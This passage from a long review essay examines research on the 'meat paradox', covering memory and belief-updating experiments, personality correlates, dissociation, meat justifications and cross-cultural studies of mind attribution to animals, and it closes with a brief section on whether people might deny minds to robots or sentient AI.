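Leach and colleagues avoided this problem in their memory experiments by controlling the evidence. They gave each person an article with eight statements for an animal's mind and eight against, so they could check what people recalled against the article without knowing what pigs are really like. Someone who later recalls five statements for a mind and three against has a bias of two towards seeing a mind, and someone who recalls four of each has no bias.

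Across the first four experiments, meat eaters recalled about 15% more of the evidence for a mind than of the evidence against it when the animal was a pet, but only about 2% more when it was a food animal. If equal recall is the standard, meat eaters are even-handed about food animals but favor evidence that pets have minds, while vegetarians and vegans favor such evidence for both.

Prior beliefs about dogs and pigs don't fully explain why people treat evidence about pets and food animals differently. In the second experiment, everyone read about pigs, but some were told that the pigs lived in a sanctuary and others that they were going to slaughter. Only the group told about the sanctuary remembered more evidence for a mind than against it (*d* = 0.57 for the difference between groups).

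In the third experiment, people read about trablans, this time as a supposedly real species from Papua New Guinea that local people kept as pets, hunted for food or rarely saw. People's recall favoured evidence of a mind more when trablans were pets than when they were wild (*p* = 0.006). Recall seemed to favour such evidence less when trablans were food than when they were wild, but this difference was less clear (*p* = 0.056). Caring for an animal may therefore do more to increase people's belief in its mind than eating it does to reduce that belief.

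In the fourth experiment, 1,000 British meat eaters thought trablans would suffer more if they were pets than if they were food, but the difference was small (*d* = 0.20, compared with about 0.88 for the tree kangaroo). The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the tree kangaroo experiment contrasted food with wild animals, not pets. Reading 16 statements about trablans' minds may also have weakened the effect of the label. Still, contrasting food with pets should have produced the larger difference, so the tree kangaroo experiment probably overestimated the effect of calling an animal food.

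Even-handed recall may be inaccurate, though, because the researchers chose to include equal numbers of statements for and against an animal having a mind, and the real evidence about pigs may not divide so evenly. Recognition tests also suggested that the bias lay in what people were willing to report, not in what they had stored in memory, so a dog lover who leaves out the unflattering statements may still remember them.

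In three further experiments, the team told people which statements to remember and which to forget. Those told to remember mostly evidence for a mind then rated the animal's mind higher (*d* = 0.48), so what people remember can shape what they believe. But the instructions made no detectable difference to their moral concern (*d* = 0.03). These experiments can't rule out a small effect of about 0.13, which is the effect expected if concern rose in the same proportion to perceived mind as in Piazza and Loughnan's first trablan study.

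### Changing one's mind by the right amount

In *Changing minds about minds*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) used probability theory as the standard for how people should revise their beliefs. People first rated how sure they were, from 0 to 100, that pigs have each of 16 capacities, such as empathy. After each answer, they got a hint that pigs do or don't have that capacity. They knew that each hint had a two-in-three chance of being accurate. Later they rated all the capacities again.

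Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the right answer for each starting point. A positive hint of this quality should double the odds, and a negative one should halve them. Someone who is 60% sure that pigs feel empathy has odds of 60 to 40. A positive hint should raise the odds to 120 to 40, or 75%, and a negative hint should lower them to 30 to 40, or about 43%. A person who says 65% after the positive hint is being too sceptical, whether or not pigs feel empathy.

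In a study of 401 meat eaters, confidence that food animals think and feel rose too little after hints that they do and fell too far after hints that they don't. In another study, people rated the positive hints as more accurate than the negative ones (74% against 66%) but still raised their confidence too little, so they weren't dismissing the positive hints as unreliable.

This pattern could arise if people generally give lower numbers the second time, but one study makes that unlikely. Participants judged statements about pigs or dogs, and half of the statements said that the animal *lacks* some mental capacity. After receiving hints, participants believed too little in the statements that supported the animal having a mind and, on average, slightly too much in the statements that denied it.

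This is better evidence of error than a low rating, but it isn't evidence that eating meat causes the error. The 400 vegetarians and vegans in a parallel study were also too sceptical, and their bias didn't differ significantly from that of meat eaters. Whether the animal was a pig or a dog made no difference either. If wanting to eat pork caused the bias, it should have been weaker in vegetarians and stronger for pigs than for dogs. In the last study, people were too sceptical even about an invented group of humans, though less so than about animals.

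People were too generous to dogs in the memory experiments and too sceptical of them in the experiments with hints. These results are compatible because the memory experiments tested which parts of a balanced article people report, while the hints tested how far people move from what they already believe. People started out more confident in the evidence for dogs' minds than for pigs' (64 against 56 out of 100), and someone who begins with a high opinion of dogs can still be slow to raise it.

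Some scientists worry that people attribute too much mind to animals, and the recall results partly support this worry. But those results mostly concern pets and don't show that people overestimate the minds of pigs or chickens. The Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* (2025) describes a study of 33 communities in which people generally agreed that animals think and feel, but also that their thinking is fundamentally different from ours.

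### Asking the experts

Comparing the public's views with those of scientists would come closer to testing whether people are right about real animals. In *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025) set out to compare a representative sample of 444 Americans with 100 researchers who study animals, but their abstract gives no results. Even a clear gap between the two groups would show that the public is wrong only if the experts are right.

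Experts have their own biases. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers, who credited many kinds of animal with emotions and consciousness but, when unsure, tended to assume these were absent. This may be sensible scientific caution, but if the public gave higher ratings, the difference might come from how each group treats uncertainty. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) discusses proposals to presume instead that animals are conscious until evidence shows otherwise. On that view, public ratings that look generous now could turn out to be too low.

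Scientists, like other people, also base their beliefs about animals' minds partly on everyday experience. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey in which 66% of animal cognition researchers agreed that day-to-day experience with animals affects these beliefs, and 90% agreed that experiments do. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that some sceptics about fish sentience depend financially on the aquaculture industry. He adds that not all sceptics stand to gain from their scepticism, and considers himself a reasonable sceptic.

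Some answers about animal minds are better than others even though experts disagree, and the disagreement matters more for some capacities and animals than for others. Few members of the public deny outright that pigs can feel. In a German survey of 1,019 people reported in *Does picture background matter?*, 86% said that pigs surely or probably experience emotions, while only 46% thought they can solve problems. The review *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering* cites a British study in which 81% of people said pigs can feel pain and 91% said dogs can. Most people who rate pigs below dogs on a seven-point scale probably agree that both can suffer, and expert surveys cannot yet establish how large the difference in ratings should be.

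## Who denies animal minds, and who finds another way out?

Meat eaters who are more conservative, less open to new ideas or fonder of meat tend to credit animals with slightly less mind. It is much less clear who lowers their opinion of an animal most when reminded of slaughter. People can also deal with the conflict by not thinking of meat as an animal, defending meat eating, belittling vegetarians or eating less meat.

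### Low ratings and falling ratings

Suppose Ruth rates a cow's mind at 3.5 whether the cow is in a field or a slaughterhouse, while Omar rates it at 5.5 in the field and 5.0 in the slaughterhouse. Ruth sees less mind in cows, but only Omar lowers his rating when the cow is in a slaughterhouse. The traits that lead people to give cows low ratings may not be the ones that lead them to lower their ratings when reminded of slaughter.

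Tan and colleagues looked for both kinds of trait in their two studies of slaughter pictures, with 311 and 232 American omnivores. The table shows how each trait correlated with overall mind ratings and who lowered their ratings more after the reminder, with *p*-values in brackets.

| Trait | Overall rating, first study | Overall rating, second study | Larger drop, first study | Larger drop, second study |
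|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and intellect combined | 0.27 | 0.18 | Low scorers (0.024) | No clear link (0.104) |
| Openness (to art and imagination) | 0.23 | 0.18 | No clear link (0.512) | Low scorers (0.016) |
| Intellect (interest in ideas) | No clear link | No clear link | Low scorers (0.023) | No clear link (0.413) |
| Emotional volatility | –0.14 | No clear link | High scorers (0.017) | No clear link (0.584) |
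| Skill at regulating emotions | Not measured | 0.22 | Not measured | Low scorers (0.040) |
| Commitment to meat | –0.19 | –0.17 | No clear link (0.220) | High scorers (0.015) |
| Dominance | –0.16 | No clear link | High scorers (0.045) | No clear link (0.187) |
| Conservatism | –0.18 | –0.17 | High scorers (0.021) | No clear link (0.227) |

The links with overall ratings held up fairly well. In both studies, people gave lower ratings if they were less open, more conservative or more committed to meat. (The paper's text reverses the direction of the first study's result for commitment, but the negative correlation is clear.)

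No trait significantly predicted a larger drop in both studies. Tan and colleagues had registered a prediction that intellect and emotional volatility would do so again in the second study, but neither did. That study tested 32 traits and scales, and three gave significant results. If none were related to the drop and the tests were independent, three or more significant results would occur by chance about one time in five.

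A significant result in one study and not the other can still reflect the same weak effect. The published statistics imply links with the drop of about 0.13 and 0.11 for openness and intellect combined. They imply links of about 0.07 and 0.16 for commitment to meat, assuming both ran in the same direction, and chance could easily explain that difference. In the second study, people one standard deviation above average in commitment lowered their ratings by roughly a quarter of a point, while those one standard deviation below barely changed theirs. I think these two traits are the best candidates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they were picked from more than 30 after the results were known.

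### Do the right people deny more?

If mind denial relieves dissonance, it should be strongest in people who badly want meat, care about animals and find inner conflict hard to bear. The result for commitment to meat fits this prediction, but it fits the attention-to-food explanation equally well, because keen meat eaters have more reason to think about taste.

The evidence on sensitivity to conflict is mixed. Volatile people and those who struggle to regulate their emotions plausibly find conflict more upsetting, and open people tend to be more comfortable with uncertainty. But Tan and colleagues also measured tolerance of ambiguity directly, and it didn't predict the drop in either study.

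The results on concern for animals are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In the first study, people who felt solidarity with animals or empathy for them gave higher ratings overall, but their ratings dropped no more than other people's. Compassion didn't clearly predict the drop in either study. Tan and colleagues suggest that caring people may stay conflicted, or may give up meat and so be missing from a sample of omnivores. That is reasonable, but it means the theory no longer clearly predicts that people who care more about animals will deny their minds more.

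Tan and colleagues expected people who want some groups to dominate others to feel less conflict about animals, and so to deny animal minds less. In the first study, those people denied them more. The researchers suggest that the slaughter pictures reminded these people of their power over animals, but the result may be unreliable. Dominance is one half of the social dominance questionnaire, and the other half, opposition to equality between groups, predicted a smaller drop in the mind people attributed to animals. The two halves correlate at about 0.83, and the analysis adjusted each for the other, so it effectively compared people with similar views on equality who differed in dominance. The questionnaire as a whole had no significant link with the drop (*p* = 0.654), and neither half had one in the second study.

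### Not thinking of the animal

Gradidge and colleagues reviewed 73 articles, of which 34 found evidence that people cope by denying animals' good qualities, including mind. Thirty-one found evidence that people defend meat as natural, normal, necessary or nice, 19 that they dissociate or avoid the issue, and 17 that they belittle vegetarians. Only two found people engaging with animals instead, for example by eating less meat. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not what people usually do, because the reviewers searched for articles about reducing dissonance.

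Dissociation means keeping meat mentally separate from the animal it came from. Kunst and Hohle (2016), in *Meat eaters by dissociation*, showed 168 Americans a photograph of a roast pig with its head either present or edited out. People who saw the headless pig felt less empathy for it (*d* of about 0.77) and were more willing to eat it (*d* of about 0.59). Yet the two groups rated the pig's capacity to feel and think similarly.

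In another experiment, 187 people saw an advertisement for lamb chops, with or without a picture of a living lamb. The picture increased empathy and made people less willing to eat the chops, but again mind ratings didn't change. So people can feel much less pity for an animal without thinking it has less of a mind. These reminders may still affect mind ratings, because with about 90 people in each group, the experiments had only a one-in-six chance of detecting a drop of 0.15 standard deviations, the size that most of the reminder experiments found.

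Benningstad, Rothgerber and Kunst (2024), in *Development of the Passive and Active Meat-Animal Dissociation Scale (MADS)*, distinguished rarely thinking about animals when eating meat (passive dissociation) from making an effort not to think about them (active dissociation). Among 300 American meat eaters, the two were uncorrelated. Passive dissociation went with lower ratings of animals' capacity to feel (–0.18) and to think (–0.19). Active dissociation had no link with ratings of their capacity to feel (–0.02) but went with higher ratings of their capacity to think (0.21).

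Passive dissociation therefore seems to accompany a low opinion of animals' minds, while active dissociation looks more like an alternative to it. Someone who thinks pigs are simple creatures has little reason to try to forget them. Active dissociation also may not bring much relief. Among 231 meat industry workers, those who dissociated more actively reported more stress at work (0.36). These workers didn't differ significantly from the 300 ordinary consumers in either form of dissociation, although Bastian and Loughnan had expected people in such jobs to rely more on active defences.

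It is uncertain how much dissociation affects what people eat. When Benningstad and colleagues repeated the roast pig experiment with 628 people, the head again put people off (*d* = 0.52), but few everyday meals include a head. In 2025, Buttlar and colleagues analysed 1,189 Americans' reactions to meat dishes and found that cutting up or mincing the meat made no clear difference to how much people wanted to eat it (*p* = 0.593). Wanting to eat something also does not always lead to eating it. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* describes a review of 21 publications on dissociation, none of which seems to have measured behaviour.

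### Natural, normal, necessary and nice

Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015), in *Rationalizing meat consumption*, asked 176 meat-eating students at the University of Pennsylvania for three reasons why eating meat is OK. Of the reasons they gave, 83% were that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. For example, a student might say that humans evolved to eat meat, that everyone does it, that people need the protein, or that it tastes good. Among 107 adults recruited online, these four kinds of answer made up 91% of the reasons.

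The researchers then measured how strongly 171 students in Melbourne agreed with the four justifications, known as the 4Ns. Each student also rated a cow on 20 mental capacities and circled which of 26 animals they felt obliged to show moral concern for.

| Diet | People | Agreement with the 4Ns (1 to 7) | Cow's mind (1 to 7) | Animals circled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnivores | 73 | 4.06 | 4.56 | 52% |
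| Limited meat, such as only fish or chicken | 40 | 2.58 | 4.97 | 72% |
| Vegetarians and vegans | 58 | 1.82 | 5.51 | 96% |

People who agreed more with the justifications saw less mind in the cow, even after the researchers adjusted for social dominance. But they didn't adjust for diet. The differences between the three diet groups alone would produce a correlation of about –0.35, even if justifications and mind ratings were unrelated within each group.

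Tan and colleagues' first study avoids this problem because it included only omnivores. Those who defended eating meat more strongly as nice gave animals lower mind ratings (–0.25), but their ratings didn't clearly drop more after the reminder. This suggests that people who justify eating meat also tend to see less mind in animals.

That doesn't settle whether using one defence at a given moment makes another unnecessary. A man who has just told his daughter that people need meat to stay healthy may feel no need to add that sheep are stupid, even if he generally believes both. To test this, experimenters could ask half of a group of meat eaters to explain why eating meat is acceptable, then show everyone a sheep on its way to slaughter. If justification replaces mind denial, those who explained themselves should lower their ratings of the sheep's mind less than the others do.

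### Belittling vegetarians

A vegetarian at the table can make meat eaters uncomfortable because her diet implies that they could give up meat too. *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters* (2014) treats the mere presence of vegetarians as a possible source of this dissonance and lists denying animals' minds among the ways meat eaters respond.

Meat eaters can also think less of vegetarians. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat eaters what words came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. Those who expected harsher moral judgement from vegetarians gave more negative words. They may have been defending themselves, but people who already dislike vegetarians may also be quicker to assume that vegetarians are judgemental. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) explain that each person gave three words and only one had to be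 negative, so the 47% reflects less hostility than it seems to.

In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont studied reactions to people who call an animal "someone" instead of "something". Across three studies with 1,409 British adults, omnivores were less keen to get to know such people and thought them less compassionate. Vegetarians who ate eggs or dairy were also less keen to get to know them, perhaps because they felt criticised for eating these foods or just found the wording odd. These results don't show whether people who belittle vegetarians have less need to deny animals' minds.

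### Eating less meat

Reminders of the animal can also make people more willing to choose vegetarian food. In the repeat of the roast pig experiment, people who saw the head were more likely to say they would choose a vegetarian alternative (*d* = 0.28, *p* = 0.001). Kunst and Hohle had found a similar but less certain difference among 101 people, who rated their likelihood of choosing the vegetarian dish at 52 out of 100 with the pig's head and 38 without it (*p* = 0.065).

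Intentions to eat less meat may not last. Gradidge and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which people's discomfort and their willingness to eat less meat faded within two weeks, as they came to doubt the information or compared eating meat with worse things. The review also cites a survey in which 23% of Americans said in 2019 that they were eating less meat, but some of them may have been mistaken, because some people underestimate how much they eat.

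The Melbourne students who limited their meat gave the cow's mind a rating between those of the omnivores and the vegetarians, but here too either the diet or the belief could have come first. Gradidge and colleagues also cite research in which pescatarians, who eat fish but no other meat, were more willing than vegetarians to deny that fish feel pain. This could be because pescatarians care less about animals in general. Comparing how the two groups rate pigs and cows would help test that explanation.

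### Men and women

Gradidge and colleagues reviewed 22 articles on gender, 15 of which found consistent differences. Men were more inclined to defend eating meat openly, while women were more inclined to avoid thinking about the animal. Piazza and colleagues, for example, found that men in a sample of 192 Americans agreed with the 4Ns more than women did (6.02 against 5.36 on a nine-point scale, a *d* of about 0.4).

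Women reported more dissociation than men, meaning they tried harder not to think about the animal, in both of Kunst and Hohle's samples that measured this habit and in two of Benningstad and colleagues' three. Even so, the pig's head affected men and women about equally. Women may be more likely to notice or admit the effort without being more easily put off their food. These findings do not establish that learning an animal will be eaten lowers men's opinion of its mind more than women's.

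### Milk

Dairy farming can harm cows even though drinking milk doesn't require eating them. In *Don't mind milk?*, Ioannidou, Lesk and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same defences appear with dairy. In a preregistered experiment, they told 345 consumers of animal products about either higher or lower levels of harm to dairy cows. According to *Dairy Farming Denial*, a Faunalytics summary written for animal advocates, people credited cows with more mind after reading about organic farms than after reading about conventional ones, but those who read about conventional farms were more inclined to cut down on dairy.

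Mind denial and the intention to change can therefore both be stronger after the same reminder. The averages don't show whether the same people did both, or whether some decided to drink less milk while others decided that cows aren't much bothered.

As in the reminder experiments, the more pleasant description may have raised the mind ratings, or people may see less mind in any victim of harm. A group that read nothing about farming would help separate these explanations. Most participants were highly educated white women, so the result may not apply to others.

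People who have already changed their diet once may find it easier to do so again. Faunalytics' *Vegetarians Choose Change Over Justification For Dairy* describes an experiment with 378 American vegetarians, some of whom read about dairy's effects on animals, health and the environment. They were more inclined to change their diet than to justify it. Unlike an omnivore giving up meat, a vegetarian giving up milk is extending an existing commitment rather than abandoning one.

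## Does mind denial differ between cultures?

Mind denial may differ between cultures, but few researchers have compared how much mind people in different cultures see in the animals they eat. In one experiment, a reminder of slaughter led French people to see less mind in cows but had no clear effect on Chinese people. In another study, Hindus saw more mind in sacred animals than in other animals, but Muslims did not show the same pattern.

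Comparing cultures is a good test of the theory because it holds the animal constant. If Americans see more mind in horses than in cows, that may be because horses really do have more complex minds. Horses are equally clever in Belgium and the United States, but horse meat is a more familiar food in Belgium. If eating an animal leads people to see less mind in it, Belgians should credit horses with less mind than Americans do.

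That prediction is about people's usual opinion of an animal. The French and Chinese experiment instead tested whether cultures differ in how far that opinion falls when something reminds people of slaughter.

### Cows in France and China

In *Confronting the meat paradox in different cultural contexts*, Tian, Hilton and Becker (2016) ran two experiments with Chinese and French participants. Both experiments measured how willing people were to eat beef and how much mind they attributed to cows.

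The first experiment, with 520 people, was about producing meat. Chanut (2019), who reused the materials for a French master's thesis, *Dissonance cognitive et consommation de viande*, describes four versions:

- *Slaughter*: a photograph of a cow, with a sentence saying that it would go to an abattoir the next day.
- *Pasture*: a photograph of a cow, with a sentence saying that it would go to another pasture the next day.
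- *Meat*: a diagram of a cow's body with the names of the cuts.
- *Control*: no picture.

People were less willing to eat beef after the slaughter version than after the diagram. The French participants also attributed less mind to cows when the materials stressed the link between meat and the animal, while the Chinese participants did not. Chanut describes the French effect as only slightly significant.

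In the second experiment, which was about turning meat into a meal, 518 people saw either a recipe or material emphasising that beef comes from an animal. Those reminded of the animal were less willing to eat beef and attributed less mind to cows. This time, Tian and colleagues report the drop in mind attribution for participants in general, not just the French.

According to Gradidge and colleagues, the researchers' explanation for the first result is that people in China are more likely to have seen animals slaughtered, so they are less shocked by the idea, feel less dissonance and have less need to deny that cows have minds.

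This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the other results very well. The slaughter version seems to have put both Chinese and French participants off beef, so it must have bothered them to some extent. And if familiarity with slaughter protects people from dissonance, it is unclear why a gentler reminder that beef comes from cows would lower their ratings in the second experiment. Tian and colleagues conclude that people's strategies depend on both culture and context, which is consistent with all these results but doesn't predict them.

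The French may also have more to lose by giving up beef. *Attitudes toward beef and vegetarians in Argentina, Brazil, France, and the USA* (2016) found that the French and Argentines were the most favourable to beef of the four nationalities. That study measured attitudes, not mind attribution, and didn't include China. But pork is more common than beef in China, so Chinese participants may have found it easier to give up some beef than to change their view of cows.

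There may also be no cultural difference to explain. Suppose Tian and colleagues split their 520 participants evenly between two countries and four versions, with 65 people per group. If slaughter lowered French ratings by 0.40 standard deviations and Chinese ratings by 0.10, only the French drop would be significant (*p* = 0.02), but the two drops would not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.23). With groups this size, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the usual drop of about 0.15 standard deviations in either country.

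Chanut repeated the first experiment with 110 people in France and found no significant effect on either mind attribution or willingness to eat meat. This is weak evidence against the original result because, with about 27 people per version, a difference between two groups had to exceed half a standard deviation to be significant.

The recipe experiment is more informative about why people deny minds. A recipe gives people reason to think about how beef tastes. If attention to taste lowers perceived mind, the people who saw the recipe should have rated cows' minds lower, but they rated them higher. Dissonance explains this result better than attention to taste does. The attention explanation could still be right if the recipe group thought only about dinner and never connected it with a cow.

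### A pig's head in Ecuador

Kunst and Palacios Haugestad (2018) tested whether people get used to seeing where meat comes from. They showed people in Ecuador and the United States a pork roast, with the pig's head either present or removed. Ecuadorians see unprocessed meat more often than Americans do.

In both countries, the head made it harder for people to dissociate the meat from the animal, and they then felt more empathy for the pig and more disgust. These effects were larger in the United States. Participants' reports of how often they saw unprocessed meat supported the idea that familiarity explained this difference. Disgust and empathy predicted less willingness to eat meat about equally in both countries.

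Familiarity may not be the cause, because people who find carcasses disgusting may avoid the shops and markets that display them. The Ecuadorian comparison measured dissociation, feelings and food choices, not mind attribution, and Kunst and Hohle's similar picture didn't detectably change Americans' mind ratings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Americans are more inclined than Ecuadorians to deny animals' minds.

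In a 2020 study, participants in the Republic of Ireland thought animals were more capable of feeling pain than participants in Scotland or England did. Gradidge and colleagues call this difference puzzling. Familiarity also can't easily explain it, because these countries produce meat in very similar ways.

### Intelligence and disgust in four groups

Ruby and Heine (2012), in *Too close to home*, asked whether people's beliefs about animals' minds predict how disgusted they would be to eat them. Their first study compared Canadians of European descent with Hong Kong Chinese, recruited at two universities. The second compared Americans of European descent with Indians, recruited online. All participants were omnivores.

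Each person rated 17 animals, including dogs, horses, cows, pigs and rats, on scales from –4 to 4. They rated how intelligent each animal was, how much it could suffer, how well it could bond with humans and how cute or ugly it was. They also rated their disgust at the thought of eating it, their willingness to eat it and how often their friends and family ate it. Half the participants answered the food questions first, and the other half answered them last.

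The first two columns of coefficients in this table show how strongly each belief predicted disgust, after adjusting for the other beliefs and the animal's appearance. The next column shows how much more disgust people reported if they had rated the animals' minds and appearance first. The last column shows how strongly the habits of friends and family predicted willingness to eat an animal, after adjusting for disgust.

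| Group | People | Intelligence | Suffering | Extra disgust after rating minds first (*d*) | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians | 76 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 532 | 0.34 | –0.02 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Americans | 96 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Indians | 92 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Intelligence predicted disgust in all four groups, while the capacity to suffer predicted it in none. Ruby and Heine suggest that animal welfare campaigns might do better to emphasise intelligence. But someone who thinks a pig is intelligent probably also thinks it can suffer, so the capacity to suffer could matter a good deal and still add nothing to the prediction once intelligence is in the model.

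Thinking about animals' minds first seemed to affect Canadians and Americans more than Hong Kong Chinese and Indians, but the evidence for this difference is uneven. Ruby and Heine report a significant difference between Canadians and Hong Kong Chinese (*p* < 0.02), which is surprising because the two effects are so close and there were only 76 Canadians. The gap between Americans and Indians was wider but not significant (*p* = 0.075).

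The habits of friends and family mattered more in Hong Kong and India. Ruby and Heine didn't test whether this affects mind denial, but it might, because people should feel less dissonance about something they haven't freely chosen. A student in Hong Kong who thinks of dinner as the family's decision may have less reason to doubt that a duck has a mind.

Ruby and Heine collected data that could test mind denial. Half of the participants answered questions about eating each animal before rating its intelligence and capacity to suffer, and the other half answered them afterwards. If thinking of animals as food lowers perceived mind, the first group should have given lower ratings. Ruby and Heine analysed how the order affected disgust, but didn't report how it affected the mind ratings.

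### When meat is the exception

Eating meat may conflict with different values in India than in the United States. A study summarised by the food-research site TABLE found that vegetarianism in the United States centres on animal welfare, the environment and concern for others, while in India it has more to do with purity, authority and tradition. A man who feels uneasy about eating goat curry because his parents consider meat polluting is unlikely to feel much better if he decides that goats have little intelligence.

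Khara, Riedy and Ruby (2021) studied the conflict in India and Australia in *A cross cultural meat paradox*. They point out that most earlier research came from Western countries where eating meat is the norm, while India has a long commitment to vegetarianism that is now being challenged. *Exploring meat-eating practices in Mumbai and Sydney* (2021), a thesis on the same two countries, puts yearly meat consumption per person at about 95 kilograms in Australia and about 4 kilograms in India, where it is rising. Both works are qualitative, so they can describe how people experience the conflict but not measure whether Indians or Australians lower their opinion of animals more.

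In *Mind your meat*, Manokara, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how much mind people attribute to different animals. They first asked 70 Hindus in Singapore, none of them vegetarian, to evaluate 19 animals. The answers divided the animals into three groups: holy animals that people don't eat, food animals that aren't sacred, and neutral animals that are neither sacred nor eaten. Participants saw more mind in the holy animals than in the others. The researchers found the same result among 100 Hindus in India but not among 90 Muslims.

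This shows that people's view of an animal's mind can depend on its place in their culture as well as on the animal itself. It is weaker evidence that eating an animal lowers its perceived mind. The important comparison for that claim is between food animals and neutral ones, but the main finding was that people attributed more mind to holy animals than to the others. Reverence could raise people's opinion of cows without anyone denying the minds of chickens. In Leach and colleagues' trablan experiment, too, keeping the animal as a pet had a clearer effect than eating it.

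Religion is also only a rough guide to what people eat. Of the 730 Hindus in *Culture, meat, and cultured meat*, 18% ate beef, 19% ate pork and 68% ate poultry, while only 24% were vegetarian. Comparing Hindus who eat beef with Hindus who don't would help separate the effect of eating cows from the effect of belonging to a religion that honours them.

Pigs would also make a useful test. Islam forbids pork because it considers pigs unclean, not holy. If people see more mind in an animal simply because they don't need to justify eating it, Muslims should see more mind in pigs than pork-eating Hindus do, as long as the two groups rate other animals alike.

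Religious groups may differ in how much mind they attribute to animals in general. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* found that Muslims were the least likely to attribute consciousness and mind to animals, while Buddhists and Hindus were among the most likely. The sample was 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain, according to PetBook's *How religion shapes our view of animals*. The researchers urge "extreme caution" because the small sample forced them to combine people with very different beliefs. If the general difference is real, a Muslim's lower rating of a cow's mind may be unrelated to eating beef.

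### Comparing ratings between countries

Most of the evidence on the meat paradox comes from a few rich, English-speaking countries. The articles that Gradidge and colleagues reviewed covered at least 24 countries, but most of the samples were American, Australian, British or international. Only three articles found cultural differences, and they compared France with China, Ecuador with the United States, and Ireland with Great Britain. The main experiments on mind denial used Australian students and American adults. *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?*, a review of ways to get people to eat less meat, found 21 studies on provoking dissonance from North America and six from Europe.

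Research elsewhere often measures something other than beliefs about animals' minds. Faunalytics' *What Drives Plant-Based Eating In Different Cultures?* describes a study comparing attachment to meat in China and New Zealand. Cosmos' *Eat shoot love eat some animals not others* reports that researchers in Singapore had people rate 16 animals for warmth and competence, which overlaps with mind attribution but isn't the same. *Perceptions of Farm Animal Sentience and Suffering* is more relevant because it covers beliefs in Brazil, Russia, India, China and the United States about what farm animals can feel. A difference between countries still wouldn't by itself show mind denial, since people in one country might give all animals higher ratings.

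The people in these studies may not represent their countries. Ruby and Heine's Hong Kong sample had an average age of 20. Ruby and Heine also excluded non-omnivores, which removed 98 of 190 Indians but only 25 of 121 Americans. The remaining Indians had chosen to eat meat when about half of the original Indian sample had not, so they may have been unusually untroubled by it.

Translation is another difficulty, because words such as "mind", "wish" and "intend" may not have exact equivalents in other languages. Researchers can test a translated questionnaire, as *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* did with questions about why people eat meat. But even if a questionnaire works well in each language, a 5 in French may not mean the same as a 5 in Chinese. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, which compared Fiji with North America, notes that norms about how to think about minds also differ between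 societies. Someone who feels it is wrong to speculate about what others are thinking may give a cow a low rating for that reason alone.

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose that Claire and Wei have the same opinion of cows, and a reminder of slaughter changes it by the same amount. Claire uses the whole seven-point scale and lowers her rating from 6 to 5. Wei avoids the extremes, placing every answer halfway between Claire's and the midpoint of 4, so his rating falls half as much, from 5 to 4.5. If people in one country avoid the extremes more than people in another, mind denial could seem weaker there when it isn't.

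### Horses in Belgium, dogs in Korea

Ruby and Heine suggested a more direct test, comparing how people see an animal in countries where it is food and in countries where it is a companion. Their examples were dogs in Korea and Canada, and horses in Belgium and the United States. To allow for general differences in how people rate animals, researchers would also need to include an animal that has the same role in both countries. These ratings are invented:

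| Country | Horse | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Belgians rate horses 0.7 points lower than Americans do. They also rate dogs 0.3 points lower, though people in neither country eat dogs. Subtracting this general difference leaves 0.4 points that eating horses might explain.

The subtraction works only if Belgians rate all animals lower by the same amount, which may not be true if they avoid the ends of the scale. A stronger test would use two animals, each eaten by only one of the two groups. For example, researchers could compare Muslims who eat beef with Hindus who eat pork but not beef. If each group saw more mind in the animal it doesn't eat, a general tendency to give low or cautious ratings couldn't explain the result. Religious ideas about holy and unclean animals could still explain it, so a pair of animals without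 religious significance would be better.

Manokara and colleagues' comparison of Hindus and Muslims comes close to this design, but it centred on sacred animals. Ruby and Heine collected enough data for a rough version, because all four of their groups rated dogs, horses, cows and pigs, but they published results for the 17 animals together, not for each animal in each group.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that eating horses *causes* Belgians to see less mind in them, because Belgians could have learned as children that horses are not very clever.

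Adding a reminder of slaughter would make the test more informative. Researchers could tell some Belgians and some Americans that a horse will be slaughtered for meat, and tell others that it will stay in its field. If dissonance drives mind denial, ratings of the horse's mind should fall mainly among people who eat horse. If thinking of an animal as food is enough to lower the ratings, they should fall among Americans too, perhaps by more, because Americans are less used to thinking of horses as food.

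## Do people also deny minds to machines that they put to use?

In one experiment, people thought imaginary robots were less able to understand harm if the robots worked in radioactive mines. That looks like mind denial, but there is little other evidence that people deny minds to machines they use. People already credit today's machines with hardly any feeling, whatever the machines do, so a motive to deny them minds would make little difference.

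By 2012, Mark Coeckelbergh and Kate Darling, who write on the ethics of robots, had pointed out that people seemed likely to treat robots much as they treat animals. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* cites them and adds that researchers had yet to test whether people deny that artificial intelligence (AI) is sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain.

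### The argument from cost

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) argues that people may dismiss the idea of sentient AI, knowingly or not, to avoid the consequences of accepting it. They might have to give AI systems legal protection or even pay them for their work. Prices could rise, innovation could slow, and humans could lose some control over the machines. Caviola cites the experiments by Bastian and colleagues as a precedent, and expects groups with money at stake to campaign against recognising AI sentience.

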